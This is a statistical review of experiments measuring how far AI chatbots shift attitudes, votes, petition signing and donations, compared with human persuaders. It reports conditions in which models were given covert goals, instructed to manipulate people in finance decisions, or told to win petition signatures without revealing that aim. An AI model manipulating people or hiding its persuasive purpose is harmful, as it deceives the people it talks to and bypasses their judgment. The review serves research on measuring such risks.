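With a standard deviation of 30 and $r$ = 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 19.0. Others divide by the spread that remains once a regression has used the first answer to predict the second, which is $SD\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 18 here. So a single 5 pp shift can produce several values of *d*:

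| Divisor | Its size, pp | *d* for a 5 pp shift |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, in a varied sample | 30 | 0.17 |
| Answers, in a more uniform sample | 20 | 0.25 |
| Change scores, varied sample, $r$ = 0.8 | 19.0 | 0.26 |
| Spread left after regression, varied sample, $r$ = 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.28 |

Three of the four rows describe the same data. Dividing by the standard deviation of the change scores inflates the effect only when $r$ is above 0.5. At 0.5 the two standard deviations are equal, and below that the change scores vary more than the answers do. A reader who knows $r$ and the original standard deviation can convert any of these figures into any other, but many papers report neither.

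Percentage points can refer to a change in the share of people who agree or to a change in the average answer on a scale converted to 0–100. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues review, a propaganda article written by GPT-3 raised the share of readers who agreed with its thesis from 24.4 to 43.5 per cent, or 19.1 pp. On a five-point scale converted to 0–100, each step is 25 points. If each of those extra people had moved one step, from neutral to agreement, and no one else had moved, the average answer would have risen by 0.191 × 25 = 4.8 pp.

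Both versions can appear in one paper, and the size of the AI's lead can depend heavily on which is quoted. In average agreement, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI led by between 4.1 pp, over coached debaters, and 8.2 pp, over random laypeople. Among people who had opposed the stance at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders, and the estimated gap was 16.5 pp.

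### Odds ratios

An odds ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent gives (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25, and a rise from 50 to 60 per cent gives (60/40) / (50/50) = 1.5, although both are rises of 10 pp. Turning an odds ratio back into points therefore takes the comparison group's rate, $p_0$:

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \cdot p_0}{1 - p_0 + OR \cdot p_0}$$

An odds ratio of 1.5 takes 50 per cent up to 60, but it takes 10 per cent only to 14.3.

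A common formula converts an odds ratio into a standardized effect:

$$d = \ln(OR) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.55 \ln(OR)$$

The formula assumes that a continuous attitude lies behind each yes or no, that everyone answers yes above the same cut-off, and that attitudes in both groups follow a logistic curve with the same spread. A logistic curve looks much like the normal bell curve, and the constant in the formula comes from its standard deviation, which is $\pi/\sqrt{3}$ in the standard form. An odds ratio of 2.25 converts to a standardized mean difference of 0.45, and 1.5 converts to 0.22.

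The conversion works well when its assumptions nearly hold. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 and a chatbot moves everyone up by 5 points, so the true *d* is 0.20. If the average starts at 45, the share of people above 50 rises from 42.1 to 50.0 per cent (7.9 pp), and the formula gives 0.18. If the average starts at 30, the share rises from 21.2 to 27.4 per cent (6.2 pp), and the formula gives 0.19. Here *d* is a steadier measure than the change in the share.

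### Four measures of one conversation

All the odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report are relative to the one-sided information cards, but a participant has to do something different to count on each measure:

- Belief strengthening covers people who began neutral or on the model's side. They count if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80.
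- Belief flip covers people who began on the other side, and they count if they crossed the midpoint.
- In-principle commitment means agreeing to a step that costs no money, which was signing a petition in the policy task and asking to see a financial or health adviser in the other two.
- Monetary commitment means giving up or staking part of a bonus.

These rules count some small movements as successes and some large ones as failures. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, for example, but moving from 5 to 45 doesn't. The conversion to *d* also assumes the same cut-off for everyone, but under the strengthening rule the cut-off is 80 for a participant who starts at 60 and 95 for one who starts at 90. Converting these odds ratios to *d* would give numbers with no clear meaning.

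The published counts are enough to convert the results to percentage points. The table covers the policy task and the version of the model that had a covert goal but was not instructed to manipulate.

| Measure | After the cards | After the model | Difference, pp | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthening | 312 of 666 (46.8%) | 377 of 684 (55.1%) | 8.3 | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
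| Belief flip | 174 of 553 (31.5%) | 232 of 508 (45.7%) | 14.2 | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Petition | 409 of 1,218 (33.6%) | 462 of 1,192 (38.8%) | 5.2 | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Donation | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) | 2.5 | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |

The petition and the donation have the same odds ratio, but the model produced about twice as many extra signatures as extra donors. Only the petition result is statistically significant, because donors were rarer and their odds ratio is therefore less precise. The difference in significance does not show that the model could persuade people to sign but not to donate.

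The effect in the petition row also partly reflects belief change. Each participant saw a petition that matched their own final view, and the measure counts only signatures on the model's side, so a signature could count only if the participant ended up agreeing with the model. A model that brings more people to its side will therefore get more signatures, even if it makes nobody more willing to act on their views.

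The measures differ more in the finance task, where the effect of the same conversations ranges from 3 to 30 pp. When the model was instructed to manipulate, flips rose from 35 to 65 per cent, and the share of people who staked their bonus on their chosen portfolio rose from 52 to 62 per cent. Requests for an adviser rose only from 17 to 20 per cent, and the interval for that odds ratio (0.96 to 1.49) includes 1 (no effect). The adviser measure is ambiguous because someone the model has thoroughly convinced may see less need for a second opinion.

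Participants reported their beliefs on a 0–100 scale, so the average shift can be calculated from the data. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release those data, and a published average would make their study much easier to compare with the others.

### An 81 per cent rise in odds

Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on a five-point scale and reported the result in odds. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved to greater agreement were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people, with an interval from 26.0 to 160.7 per cent. This odds ratio of 1.81 doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 81 per cent more minds.

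The paper also gives the result as 64.4 per cent, which is 1.81/(1 + 1.81). This is how often a GPT-4 debate was more persuasive than a human one, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. A result of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

Converting this odds ratio into points also requires the spread of answers in the human debates. Two hypothetical spreads illustrate the possible range, assuming the odds ratio is the same at every step of the scale. If the people who debated a human spread their answers evenly over the five options, the GPT-4 group would finish 0.47 of a step higher, or 11.7 pp on a 0–100 scale. If 60 per cent of them chose the middle option, 15 per cent each adjacent option and 5 per cent each extreme, the gap would be 0.25 of a step, or 6.2 pp. The 8.2 pp lead of AI over random laypeople in the 2026 project falls inside that range, but so would a lead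 of 7 or 11 pp. The published odds ratio is therefore too imprecise to show whether newer models do better against ordinary people than GPT-4 did.

Two odds ratios with the same reference group can be compared by dividing one by the other. GPT-4 without personal information had odds 21.9 per cent above the human debates, with an interval from −16.2 to 77.3. Dividing 1.812, the odds ratio with personal information, by 1.219, the ratio without it, gives 1.49, so the estimated odds were about 49 per cent higher with the information. The original paper called that difference significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, with *P* = 0.07. GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human opponents, but the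 study doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

### Attitudes and acts

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pp of the £1 bonus (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6), where one point is one penny per person. The AI's effect was 14.7 pp larger because the share of people who gave was 6.0 pp higher and those who gave donated 12.9 pp more of their bonus.

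The paper's headline claim that the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers comes from the ratio of their effects, 21.3 pp to 6.6 pp, or 3.2. That ratio is much less certain than the difference. It would be 1.8 if the canvassers' true effect were at the top of its interval and 14 if it were at the bottom. The difference is 14.7 pp, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

The AI's advantage over canvassers in donations can't be compared directly with its 5.9 pp advantage on policy attitudes, because donations are measured in pennies of a bonus and attitudes in points on an opinion scale. The results therefore don't show that the AI's advantage is larger for money than for opinions. The AI also differed between the two experiments. The donation experiment used only Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier rounds, with a new instruction to give concrete facts about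 what a donation achieves.

The petition study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the conversations that change attitudes are also the ones that produce action. Its two preregistered experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The treatment group chatted for about seven minutes with a model told to get them to sign without revealing that aim, while the control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign on a petition website with their name and email address, and only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

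The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and varied the model and the prompt. The chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 pp. They also raised the share of a bonus that people donated to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 pp. This is less than a quarter of the 21.3 pp increase in the Save the Children experiment, although both experiments measured the share of a bonus donated. The petition chats had asked people to sign, so the increase in donations was a side effect.

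The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and compared eight persuasion strategies. Petition signing rose by 19.7 pp, and support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were a quarter of the scale, that increase in support would be a little under 4 pp.

The chats changed both attitudes and behaviour on average, but the study found no significant correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

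These correlations are based on very few points, and their 95 per cent intervals by the standard formula are about −0.47 to 0.55 for 15 points and −0.60 to 0.79 for eight. The data are compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one, so the correlations alone would not justify concluding that attitudes and acts are unrelated.

The results for individual prompts are better evidence. In the first experiment, prompts that told the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the other prompts, but they raised signing by 12 pp, compared with 13 pp for the others. In the second, the same strategy was among the best of the eight for attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 pp. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 pp. This matters for earlier comparisons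 because the 2025 project, in which fact-heavy instructions did best, used an attitude scale.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation based on an exploratory analysis, in which attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already agrees can't move far up a seven-point scale but may never have been asked to sign anything. The team reports a check indicating that limited room on the scale does not fully explain the pattern. If the explanation is right, attitude studies underestimate a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with its position, and mobilizing such people is much of what campaigns do near an election.

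Persuaders can still rank in the same order on attitudes and behaviour, as the AI beat the canvassers on both attitudes and donations. The evidence against attitude scales is strongest where researchers use them to rank prompts or strategies. All of the acts measured, such as giving a signature or a few pence, were also much lower-stakes than voting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to higher-stakes behaviour.

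### Answering to please the researchers

Many of these effects could be due to experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and raise their answers to oblige. Subtracting the results of a neutral chat doesn't remove this bias.

Participants are less likely to comply out of politeness when they have to give something up. The extra 21 pence per person that the AI raised for Save the Children came out of participants' own earnings, and the petition signers gave a name and an email address. The anonymous petition in the study by Akbulut and colleagues required neither, so it offers less protection against polite compliance. However, a pound is a small sum, and some people might give part of it to look generous.

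Participants' wish to please should distort comparisons between persuaders less than comparisons with a neutral chat. In the 2026 project, participants talked to an AI or a person who argued for the same stance, and they weren't told which. A wish to please should therefore raise both groups' answers by a similar amount and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The AI's 12.9 pp effect relative to a neutral chat could include some of this bias, while its 4.6 pp lead over the elite debaters should include little. The bias would not cancel completely if the AI's longer messages made the researchers' purpose more obvious.

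All eight strategies in the petition study made the same request, so participants who only wanted to oblige should have raised their support by similar amounts whatever the strategy. But the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not significant. Politeness does not easily explain that variation. The effects on signing were much more alike, from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, which is closer to what one would expect if part of the effect came from being urged to sign for seven minutes. The signatures may be real acts, but the setting may also have contributed to them, because paid participants could not easily walk away from the request.

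Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue mainly that effects still detectable five to ten months later are hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This rules out politeness as the whole explanation, but most of the immediate effect had gone by then, and the follow-up can't show how much of the lost part was persuasion that faded and how much was never persuasion. A direct test would be to tell a random half of the participants which way the researchers expect their answers to move. If their answers followed the hint, the difference between the two halves would give a rough upper estimate of how much of the effect is politeness.

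## The issues argued and the people argued with

A chatbot that argues for free buses may do well partly because few people have settled views on bus fares. The same chatbot would probably do worse arguing about abortion, or arguing for free buses to people who already want them. Researchers usually choose both the issue and the audience, and a confidence interval normally doesn't account for either choice.

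### Who picks the subject

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) began with ten stances from YouGov polls. They wanted varied policy areas, a balance of liberal and conservative positions, and moderate public support. Moderate support matters because a model can't persuade many people of something that nearly everyone already believes. Choosing such stances makes the experiment more sensitive, but it also favours issues on which a large effect is possible.

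The later experiments used a much wider set of issues. The team collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British debate, too specific to Britain, or about named individuals, which left 384. They then listed 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o supplied six sub-topics for each area and four stances for each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative, which added 360 stances. The team cut the combined list to 697 by hand. The filter on named individuals excluded questions about particular politicians, which are what election studies measure.

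Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) returned to ten issues, chosen by a vote of the elite debaters, who picked the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Every other human persuader and every model then argued the same ten. This is a good way to give people their best chance against a model, but it makes the results harder to compare with other studies, because stances that are easy for a debater to argue are probably easy for a model too. The AI's effect of 12.9 pp over a neutral chat may therefore be larger than it would be on an ordinary set of issues, though nobody has measured by how much.

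Other teams use fewer issues. The petition study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had eight. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with two, in which chatbots argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. Only the immigration half included human persuaders, so for the minimum wage the researchers used a human result from an earlier study.

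An experiment that argues only one side of an issue can also miss a difference between the sides. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice-chat experiment with about 600 people, models held different stances without any instruction to persuade. Every stance shifted opinions, but the one labelled "not far enough" had particularly strong effects, even among people who initially opposed it.

Some researchers let participants choose the topic. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 17 to 19, though half of the Americans picked a personal quality such as integrity instead. Akbulut and colleagues assigned policies at random but, to keep people interested, let those in the health task choose sleep, digestion or inflammation.

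Participants who choose their own issue will probably pay more attention, but they may also be harder to persuade. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee suggested that people may hold stronger opinions on their top issue and asked the team to discuss random assignment as an alternative. Self-selection also makes it hard to compare issues within a study. Lin and colleagues chart effects that vary by chosen issue in Canada and Poland, but the healthcare result comes only from people who care most about healthcare.

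### How much the issue changes the effect

In the 2026 project, the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Part of that variation is chance. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.1 standard deviations, so a range of 6.6 pp suggests a standard deviation of about 2.1 pp. If the conversations in the first two experiments were divided evenly among the issues, each issue had roughly 650 with an AI and 420 with a person. With a residual standard deviation of about 20 points in the answers, which is close to what the published intervals imply, chance alone would give each issue's estimate a standard error of 1.25 pp. Subtracting that variance leaves √(2.1² − 1.25²), or about 1.7 pp, as a rough estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the AI's true lead across issues.

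The AI's effect over a neutral chat could well vary more than its lead over humans, because some issues may be easy for any persuader, and subtracting the human effect removes much of that shared variation. A τ of 1.7 pp is nearly 30 per cent of an average lead of about 6 pp. If an easy issue raises both effects by the same percentage, the spread in the AI's 13.9 pp effect over a neutral chat in those experiments would also be nearly 30 per cent, or about 4 pp.

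These are rough estimates because the published models don't estimate τ for issues. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave each issue its own fixed adjustment, which allows for some stances being more popular than others but assumes that a persuader moves people equally far on every issue. They estimated the spread between human persuaders at 0.7 pp, pooled across their classes. By these estimates, the choice of issue matters more than the choice of persuader within a class.

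The petition study included a random intercept for each issue, which serves much the same purpose as the fixed adjustment. Estimating how much the treatment effect varies across petitions would require a random slope, meaning a separate effect for each petition drawn from a common distribution. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also repeated their analysis leaving out one petition at a time. That check can show whether a single petition produces the result, but not how much the result would change with eight new petitions.

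The 2025 data would give the best estimate of how much effects vary across issues. The second and third experiments had about 68 participants for each of the 697 stances, which is too few for a useful estimate of the effect on any one issue but enough to estimate this variation. The team has published its materials, so anyone could make this estimate.

#### What counts as the same issue

Lin and colleagues' Massachusetts experiment shows how much results depend on the exact statement people rate. Participants talked to a model about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs and then also answered related questions. The table covers the 193 people whose support started between 20 and 80. About half of them talked to a model arguing for a yes vote, and the rest to one arguing for a no vote.

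| Subject of the rating | Gap between the two groups, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The ballot measure | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 (10.4 to 21.8) |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 (4.5 to 13.2) |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 (1.3 to 9.2) |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6 (−0.8 to 6.1) |
| State or federal control of legalisation | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.4) |

For the same people and the same conversations, the effect falls from 22.7 pp to nothing as the question becomes less related to what the model argued. A team that averages several loosely related items into one attitude score will report a smaller effect than a team that asks only about the exact stance in the model's instructions.

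### Issues are a sample too

Readers readily accept that 1,000 persuadees stand in for a larger population. The issues in a study do the same, since hardly anyone who reads about ten UK policy stances cares only about those ten. If true effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of τ, and a study spreads its participants evenly over $k$ issues, the standard error of the average effect is

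$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $\sigma$ describes how much individual answers vary. With two equal groups, $\sigma$ is twice the unexplained standard deviation, so $\sigma$ = 30 in the free-bus example, where that standard deviation is 15 points. Adding participants shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only with more issues.

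With τ = 2 pp and ten issues, the issue term is 2/√10 = 0.63 pp. With 200 participants, the participant term is 30/√200 = 2.12 pp and the combined standard error is 2.21 pp, so the issues add little to the uncertainty. With 10,000 participants, the participant term falls to 0.30 pp and the combined standard error to 0.70 pp, most of which comes from the issues.

If two teams tested the same model with unlimited participants, each on its own ten issues, the standard error of the difference between their results would be √2 × 0.63 = 0.89 pp, and the 95 per cent margin would be 1.96 × 0.89, or about 1.75 pp. Their results could differ by that much through the choice of issues alone. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 1.59 pp from a tenfold increase in a model's computation.

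| Issues in each study | Margin on the difference if τ = 2 pp | Margin if τ = 4 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 pp | 7.8 pp |
| 10 | 1.75 pp | 3.5 pp |
| 50 | 0.8 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 697 | 0.2 pp | 0.4 pp |

The choice of issues could explain some or all of the gap between the AI models in the 2026 project and GPT-4.5 in 2025. Measured against comparison groups that received no persuasion, the later models seemed to have an effect 2.4 pp larger. The GPT-4.5 figure averages over 697 stances and the later one over ten. If the standard deviation of effects across issues (τ) is 2 pp, the margin of error from issue choice is about 1.2 pp. If τ is 4 pp, the margin is about 2.5 pp, which would cover the whole gap.

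The formula assumes the issues were drawn at random, but none of these teams drew them that way from a defined list of everything people argue about. Choosing issues by a debaters' vote, or because they have moderate support, can push every effect in a study in the same direction, and standard errors don't capture this. But the issue term largely cancels when two persuaders argue the same issues. The 2026 project can therefore compare debaters with canvassers on ten stances, and two issues may be enough to rank chatbots within one experiment, though the ranking may change on other issues.

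### Candidates and ballot measures

Election experiments give much smaller effects than policy experiments in one country but not in others. Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared people who had talked to models supporting rival candidates. The three election experiments had no neutral group, so the last column of the table estimates one model's effect as half the gap between these groups, assuming the rival models were equally persuasive.

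| Experiment | People in the analysis | Gap between the rival groups, pp (95% interval) | Half the gap, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people starting from 20 to 80 | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | 11.4 |

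The gap in Canada was 7.2 percentage points larger than in the United States, with an interval from about 4.5 to 9.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. American voters had made up their minds more firmly. In the US experiment, people's first answers and their assigned condition together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their final answers, compared with about 79 per cent in Canada and Poland.

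The Massachusetts result makes it unlikely that Americans are harder to persuade in general. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the US presidential shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", and the magazine correctly reported that the largest shift came on the ballot measure. The 22.7 pp figure overstates that shift, though, because it is the gap between models arguing opposite sides, among people without extreme views.

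Unlike the middle group, people who started with extreme views talked either to a neutral model or to one arguing against their position. Among those who started below 20, the model arguing for a yes vote raised support by 14.8 pp (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among those who started above 80, the model arguing for a no vote lowered support by 5.6 pp (2.3 to 8.9). Averaging these two effects and half the middle group's gap, weighted by the number of people in each group, gives about 9.6 pp per model. The 2025 project, on British policy stances, found an average of 9.4 pp against a control group.

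That near-match could be a coincidence. The two experiments differ in country, model and length of conversation, and in Massachusetts the models always argued against people with extreme views. Still, the models moved people several times as far on a policy question as on a choice between two famous candidates, even though the same team ran both experiments. A benchmark built on policy stances would badly overestimate how far a chatbot could move voters in an American presidential race.

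The models' instructions can affect the gap as much as the country does. The Canadian and Polish figures in the table come from the team's standard instructions. When the researchers told the models not to use facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 pp in Canada and 7.7 pp in Poland. The Canadian gap without facts was 4.2 pp, close to the American gap with facts.

How the voting question is framed also affects the measured effect. Poland elects its president in two rounds, and Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote in each. Compared with the pro-Trzaskowski model, the pro-Nawrocki model raised Nawrocki's share by 6.3 pp in the first round and by 13.3 pp in a run-off between the two candidates. The pro-Trzaskowski model's corresponding effects were 9.5 and 11.4 pp. The conversations and voters were the same for both rounds, but the pro-Nawrocki effect was about twice as large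 in the run-off because the ballot had fewer names.

### Investments, policies and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, with public policy in between. They conclude that results in one domain don't predict results in another. The health result is partly due to how persuasive the information cards were (see the section on comparison conditions). People also rated different things in each domain.

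The finance task uses the 0–100 scale to measure how someone would split an imaginary sum between two funds. The health task uses it to measure a preference between two supplements, and the policy task uses it to measure a position on a real proposal. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, so participants could have held opinions about them for only a few minutes, though they may already have had views about risk or pills. Some of the difference between the finance and policy results probably comes from comparing new opinions with old ones, and a study of real investments that people already own might produce results closer to those of the policy task.

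Hölbling and colleagues report the opposite order in their meta-analysis, where a statistical model combining several study features gave stronger effects for health topics than for political ones. Their effects are differences between AI and human persuaders, whereas the DeepMind effects are relative to cards, so the two orderings need not conflict. They also warn that their combined model has many predictors and few studies, so it may overfit to chance patterns in those studies. Neither result justifies a general rule about which domain is most vulnerable.

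### Three countries

The same DeepMind project is one of the few to include participants outside Europe and North America, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. For each of four outcomes in three domains, the team tested whether the outcome was equally common in every country, and it never was. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons. The UK and the US did not differ significantly in 9 of 14. (Four outcomes in three domains would make only 12 British–American pairs, so the 14 may be a slip.)

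These tests are weaker evidence about persuasion than they look, because the team pooled the conditions within each country before comparing how often people strengthened a belief, signed or paid. If Indian participants sign more petitions whatever they have just read, they will differ from British participants in this test even if the model has the same effect in both countries. A test of the persuasive effect would compare the model with the cards within each country, then check whether that difference varies by country.

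Each country also had its own three policies, such as farm subsidy reform in India, and its own pair of funds. Comparing the countries on policy therefore involves comparing different sets of issues. Participants could give up a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 in the policy task and £1, $1 or ₹180 in the finance task. At recent exchange rates ₹180 is about two dollars, so Indian participants had less at stake than Americans in the policy task and more in the finance task.

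The results fit the idea that people in different countries use the response options differently. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in principle and with money in health and policy, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs in either domain. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate in the policy task. Any ranking of countries by how easily a chatbot persuades them would therefore depend on the outcome chosen. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one country may not hold in another, and the data support that.

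### Starting attitude and the size of the headline

On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 90 can move up by at most 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can move up by 80. Suppose a chat moves everyone 15 per cent of the way from their starting point to 100. A person who starts at 20 gains 12 points, a person at 50 gains 7.5, and a person at 80 gains 3. The average for equal numbers of each is 7.5. A study that recruited only people who start at 20 would report 12, which is 60 per cent more, with the same model and the same messages.

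Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report an average effect of 9.4 percentage points (pp) across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed with the stance, which is 62 per cent more. If half of the participants initially disagreed, the effect on the others must have averaged only 3.6 pp. They also used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information, and estimated the effect of those combinations.

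| | Everyone | People who disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the conditions tested | 9.4 pp | 15.2 pp |
| Most persuasive combinations | 15.9 pp | 26.5 pp |

All four figures come from one paper. The largest is 2.8 times the smallest, and a journalist could quote any of them accurately. The 26.5 pp figure is the right one for how much an optimised chatbot might persuade opponents who agree to talk to it. Comparing it with another study's average over all participants could easily lead a reader to mistake a difference in audiences for a large advance in technology.

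Some studies test persuasion only on people who disagree with the model's argument. Costello and his co-authors enrolled only believers in their conspiracy experiment, and Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each participant's initial view, so their averages correspond to the right-hand column. To allow comparison with studies of general audiences, the researchers would need to publish the effect at several levels of initial agreement, or the data needed to calculate it.

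The gap between persuaders also depends on the audience's starting attitude. In the 2026 project, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues say that limited room at the top of the scale may explain part of the difference. A study with a more sceptical audience could therefore find more than twice the lead with the same persuaders.

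The team examined 14 characteristics of persuadees, and only one other, knowledge about the issue, made a statistically significant difference. The AI's lead was 7.0 pp among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 pp among those at the 75th. Across 49 subgroups, the lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp and was significant in 45. Scientific American likewise reported that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade in the election experiments. On this evidence, researchers who want comparable results should match their samples on starting attitude before age or sex.

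Reporting only on opponents can bias attitude and behaviour effects in opposite directions. In the petition study, a report on opponents alone would inflate the attitude effect but hide much of the effect on signing, because most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

#### When a subgroup moves by itself

Selecting people by their first answer creates a second problem in studies that only compare answers before and after. A person's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so someone who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a less extreme one the next time. In the free-bus example, 80 per cent of a starting difference from the average carries over. If the average answer is 50, people who first answer 20 would average 26 the second time without hearing any argument. A before-and-after study of these opponents would count those 6 points as persuasion.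 A comparison group of similar opponents removes the error, because their answers also move toward the average.

The Canadian experiment offers a likely example of this drift. Among Carney's supporters, those who had not been certain to vote rated their likelihood of voting 5.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Carney model. Those who had started at 100 ended 1.2 points lower, although the model was urging them to support him. Lin and colleagues attributed a similar fall in Poland to drift, since people at the top of the scale can only go down. Some of the 5.4-point rise is probably upward drift. Carney supporters who talked to his model ended only 0.5 points above those who talked to his rival's, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7, although that comparison includes supporters at every starting point.

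Limited room on the scale still affects comparisons between groups. Among Trump supporters in the US who were less than certain to vote, the pro-Trump model raised the likelihood of voting by 4.0 points more than the pro-Harris model did. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Harris supporters showed the same pattern, with differences of 5.2 and 0.5 points. Lin and colleagues chose these splits after seeing the data, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

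### Who volunteers

Nearly all the persuadees in this literature come from paid survey panels. Lin and colleagues recruited their American sample on Prolific and a similar site, CloudResearch Connect. Persuadees in the 2026 project earned about £12 an hour. Hackenburg's teams also filtered their recruits, using the writing test in 2025 and a check in 2026 that excluded anyone GPT-4 judged not to be engaging with the task. These filters keep out bots and people who type nonsense, but they also remove people who would barely read a chatbot's messages.

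Samples of volunteers could overstate the effect on the public. Volunteers may be more open to persuasion than other people would be in the same conversation, and most other people would never have the conversation or would leave after a few seconds.

A referee of the *Nature* paper worried that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. Lin and colleagues' analysis gives this worry some support. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for the characteristics on which an effect depends. In Canada the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. If people who distrust AI tend to avoid such studies, the measured average effect is too high. In Poland the most important characteristic was age, and older people were persuaded less. Both analyses were exploratory.

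Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the AI's lead over human persuaders held in nearly every subgroup. It also held when they counted only each persuadee's first session, which matters because many took part in several. But everyone in these subgroups had agreed to take part, so the results don't show how people who refused would have responded, as the team acknowledges. This is a smaller problem for the AI's lead over human persuaders than for its effect relative to a neutral chat, because volunteers who are easy to persuade would raise both the AI's effect and the human one.

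The number of people who would have the conversation probably matters more. Conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and his co-authors say in their 2025 and 2026 papers that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey. Suppose a campaign messages 1,000 people, 50 of them talk to its chatbot for as long as the volunteers did, and the effect on those 50 is 10 pp. The average effect over everyone the campaign contacted is then 0.5 pp. A planner needs that average to compare the chatbot with leaflets or phone calls, but a survey experiment estimates only the effect on people who have the conversation.

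### Who leaves before the end

When people drop out before random assignment, this changes whom the study describes, but the comparison stays fair because those who remain are still assigned at random. Dropout after assignment can make the groups differ.

In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions finished the study, a dropout rate of 6.1 per cent. In Canada, 1,530 of 1,694 finished, a rate of 9.7 per cent. In Poland, 2,118 of 2,380 finished, a rate of 11.0 per cent, but that count begins with everyone who started the study and may include people who left before interacting with a model. All three rates are higher than those in the British projects, which were at most 5.0 per cent.

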